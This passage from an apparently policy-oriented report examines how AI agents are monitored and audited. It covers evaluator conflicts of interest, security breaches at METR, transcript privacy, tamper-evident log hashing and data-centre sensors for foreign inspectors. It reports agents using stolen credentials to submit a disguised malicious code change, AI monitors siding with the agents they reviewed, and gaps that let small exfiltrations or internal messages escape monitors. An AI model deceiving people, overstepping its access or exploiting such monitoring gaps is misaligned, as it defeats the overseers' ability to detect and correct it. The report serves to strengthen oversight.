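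Evaluators that refuse payment from developers, as METR and Transluce do, avoid one conflict of interest but still depend on donors and on free access to models. A better solution might be a common fund that every large developer pays into, with an independent board that assigns evaluators to companies. Developers would still pay for evaluations but could no longer reward a lenient evaluator with the next contract.

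Strict conflict-of-interest rules also shrink an already small pool of experts. The companies have discussed barring anyone embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. This would protect trade secrets, but METR is evaluating both Anthropic and OpenAI, and few organisations could take its place. Anthropic's arrangement instead relies on a barrier inside METR that prevents other METR researchers, even those who work with Anthropic on other projects, from seeing what the embedded team sees. Demand for these experts will grow when Illinois begins to require independent audits of large developers, which *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (MINT Research, 2026) dates to 2028.

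More money will not immediately produce reliable methods for evaluating populations of agents. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, told NPR that results become less accurate as evaluators move from single models to systems of many agents (*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026). Even a fully independent evaluator can therefore reach the wrong conclusion about a population.

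### The monitor as a target

A central log of agents' activity would be very useful to a thief because it can contain source code, customers' messages, and any passwords or security weaknesses the agents found. Copies held by an outside evaluator need the same protection as the original.

METR (2026) disclosed two attacks on its systems. In March, someone stole a key that gave access to publicly available models and, over three weeks, used credits worth about $600,000. The key was on a researcher's personal cloud machine, where a fault in an app had silently switched off the login check. METR did not notice the extra usage for some time, partly because its evaluations normally use models heavily and produce many spurious errors. In May, attackers who may have wanted access to unreleased models probed METR's public services. During that period, a flaw in one service could have exposed unpublished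 results, including sensitive data that METR had accidentally put in the wrong database. An independent researcher reported the flaw, and METR believes nobody stole sensitive data.

METR already kept its most sensitive material behind internal barriers, but the misplaced data show that an ordinary mistake can bypass them. An operator can reduce the damage from such mistakes by removing passwords from transcripts before storing them, storing different projects separately, and deleting routine text sooner than flagged text. Each measure has a drawback. Early deletion, for example, can remove routine text that investigators sometimes need to see how a problem began.

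Customers have a stronger claim to privacy than a developer's internal agents do. A customer's agent may read medical letters or unpublished accounts, and a monitor that examines its whole trajectory reads them too. Anthropic's ban on sharing customer data with METR protects people who never agreed to an inspection, but it also prevents METR from examining customers' agents directly. One compromise is to have software check all the activity and show a person only the flagged passage, with names removed.

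Evaluators also want privacy. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic lets outside testers use its models without storing their inputs or the models' outputs. This prevents the company from studying the tests in advance. But if a tester's agents break into something, the developer has no transcript, so the tester has to keep a protected one.

Trade secrets are the hardest material to separate from safety information, because how a model was trained may be commercially valuable and may also explain why it attacked another company. Evaluators and developers could submit disputed redactions to a referee who is allowed to read the full text, such as a retired judge or a regulator's technical staff. OpenAI partly does this by letting Transluce take disputes to the safety committee, but that committee belongs to the foundation that controls OpenAI.

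### AI monitors and their administrators

AI models will do most of the transcript reading, whoever runs the monitor. Investigators at OpenAI relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, even though copies of it had joined the attack, and it often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to a private Hugging Face code repository under a harmless description. The first AI analysis did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second AI analysis suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, because the other agents on the board had approved the change.

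The investigators did not catch either model lying, but a shared bias was enough to do harm because the second opinion made the error worse. Cross-checks by a model from another family would help, but developers may not want a competitor's model to read their secrets. An openly available model running on the evaluator's own machines inside the developer's building would avoid sending the transcripts to a rival, though it may be less capable. People should also read a random sample of transcripts that no model has flagged.

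The person who administers the monitor can usually mute alerts or delete records. Standard practice in other fields is to require a second person's approval for any such change and to send a record of it to a system that neither person administers.

An outsider can also help detect tampering with a log without reading it. Every hour, the developer's software computes a hash of the log, a short string of characters that changes if anyone alters even one letter, and immediately sends it to the outsider. If investigators later need the log, they compute the hash again and compare it with the outsider's copy. If the two differ, someone has changed the log. Even if they match, the log may have been incomplete from the start, so investigators would still need to compare it with another record, such as the data-centre owner's count of traffic.

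### Inspectors from another country

A foreign government may trust neither the developer nor the other country's institute. Researchers have been studying what such a government could verify with sensors in data centres, mostly for treaties that would limit the training or use of large models. The readiness judgements below come from *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) and *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026).

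| Technique | What an inspector could learn | What it would miss | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jointly monitored gates, fences and cameras | Whether AI chips enter or leave the site | What the chips compute | High feasibility, in under two years |
| A recording device on the data centre's outside link | What traffic crossed the link, for checking against the operator's declarations | Messages that stay inside, and whether the declared work was allowed | A schematic design |
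| Taps on connections between servers | Samples of data going into and out of groups of chips | Detail visible only at the chip | Difficult, but easier than at the chip |
| Taps on the chips' own connections | Data moving between a chip and its memory or other chips | The purpose of the work | Very difficult |

The monitored gates have a precedent in the START arms-control treaty, which let each side's inspectors continuously monitor the entrances of certain missile plants on the other side. Such gates would help enforce a limit on the number of chips but would provide no information about agents.

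The device on the outside link comes closer. A tap copies the data passing through the link, and the device processes the copy so that both sides can rely on it later. The inspecting country needs to know that the host has not rigged the device, and the host needs to know that the device is not a spying tool. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* deliberately does not cover which work an agreement should allow or whether the declared work complies.

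Such a device would be best at detecting large transfers. Copying one terabyte of model weights over a connection of 100 megabits a second would take about 22 hours, which is hard to miss if the inspector knows what normal traffic looks like. The device could more easily miss a stolen password, which fits in a single packet. In the Hugging Face case, it could have recorded traffic to outside services, but not the messages the agents wrote in a store inside OpenAI's network, which would not have crossed the outside link it monitors. It would also have missed whatever the agents did from another company's cloud once they had a base there.

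*Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests that taps deeper inside the data centre might confirm that most of a cluster's memory holds a declared set of weights, which would leave little room for a hidden second model. The taps still would not show whether the declared model was running one agent or ten thousand, or whether any agent had left its task. To check that, inspectors would need transcripts and the operator's written boundaries, which are the material that companies and governments are least willing to show to foreign inspectors.

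No sensor of this kind is close to giving a foreign government a live view of what agents are doing. The evidence it can get most easily is in the logs of organisations in its own territory whose systems agents have entered. It doesn't need a treaty to require those organisations to keep such logs for longer than the usual 90 days.
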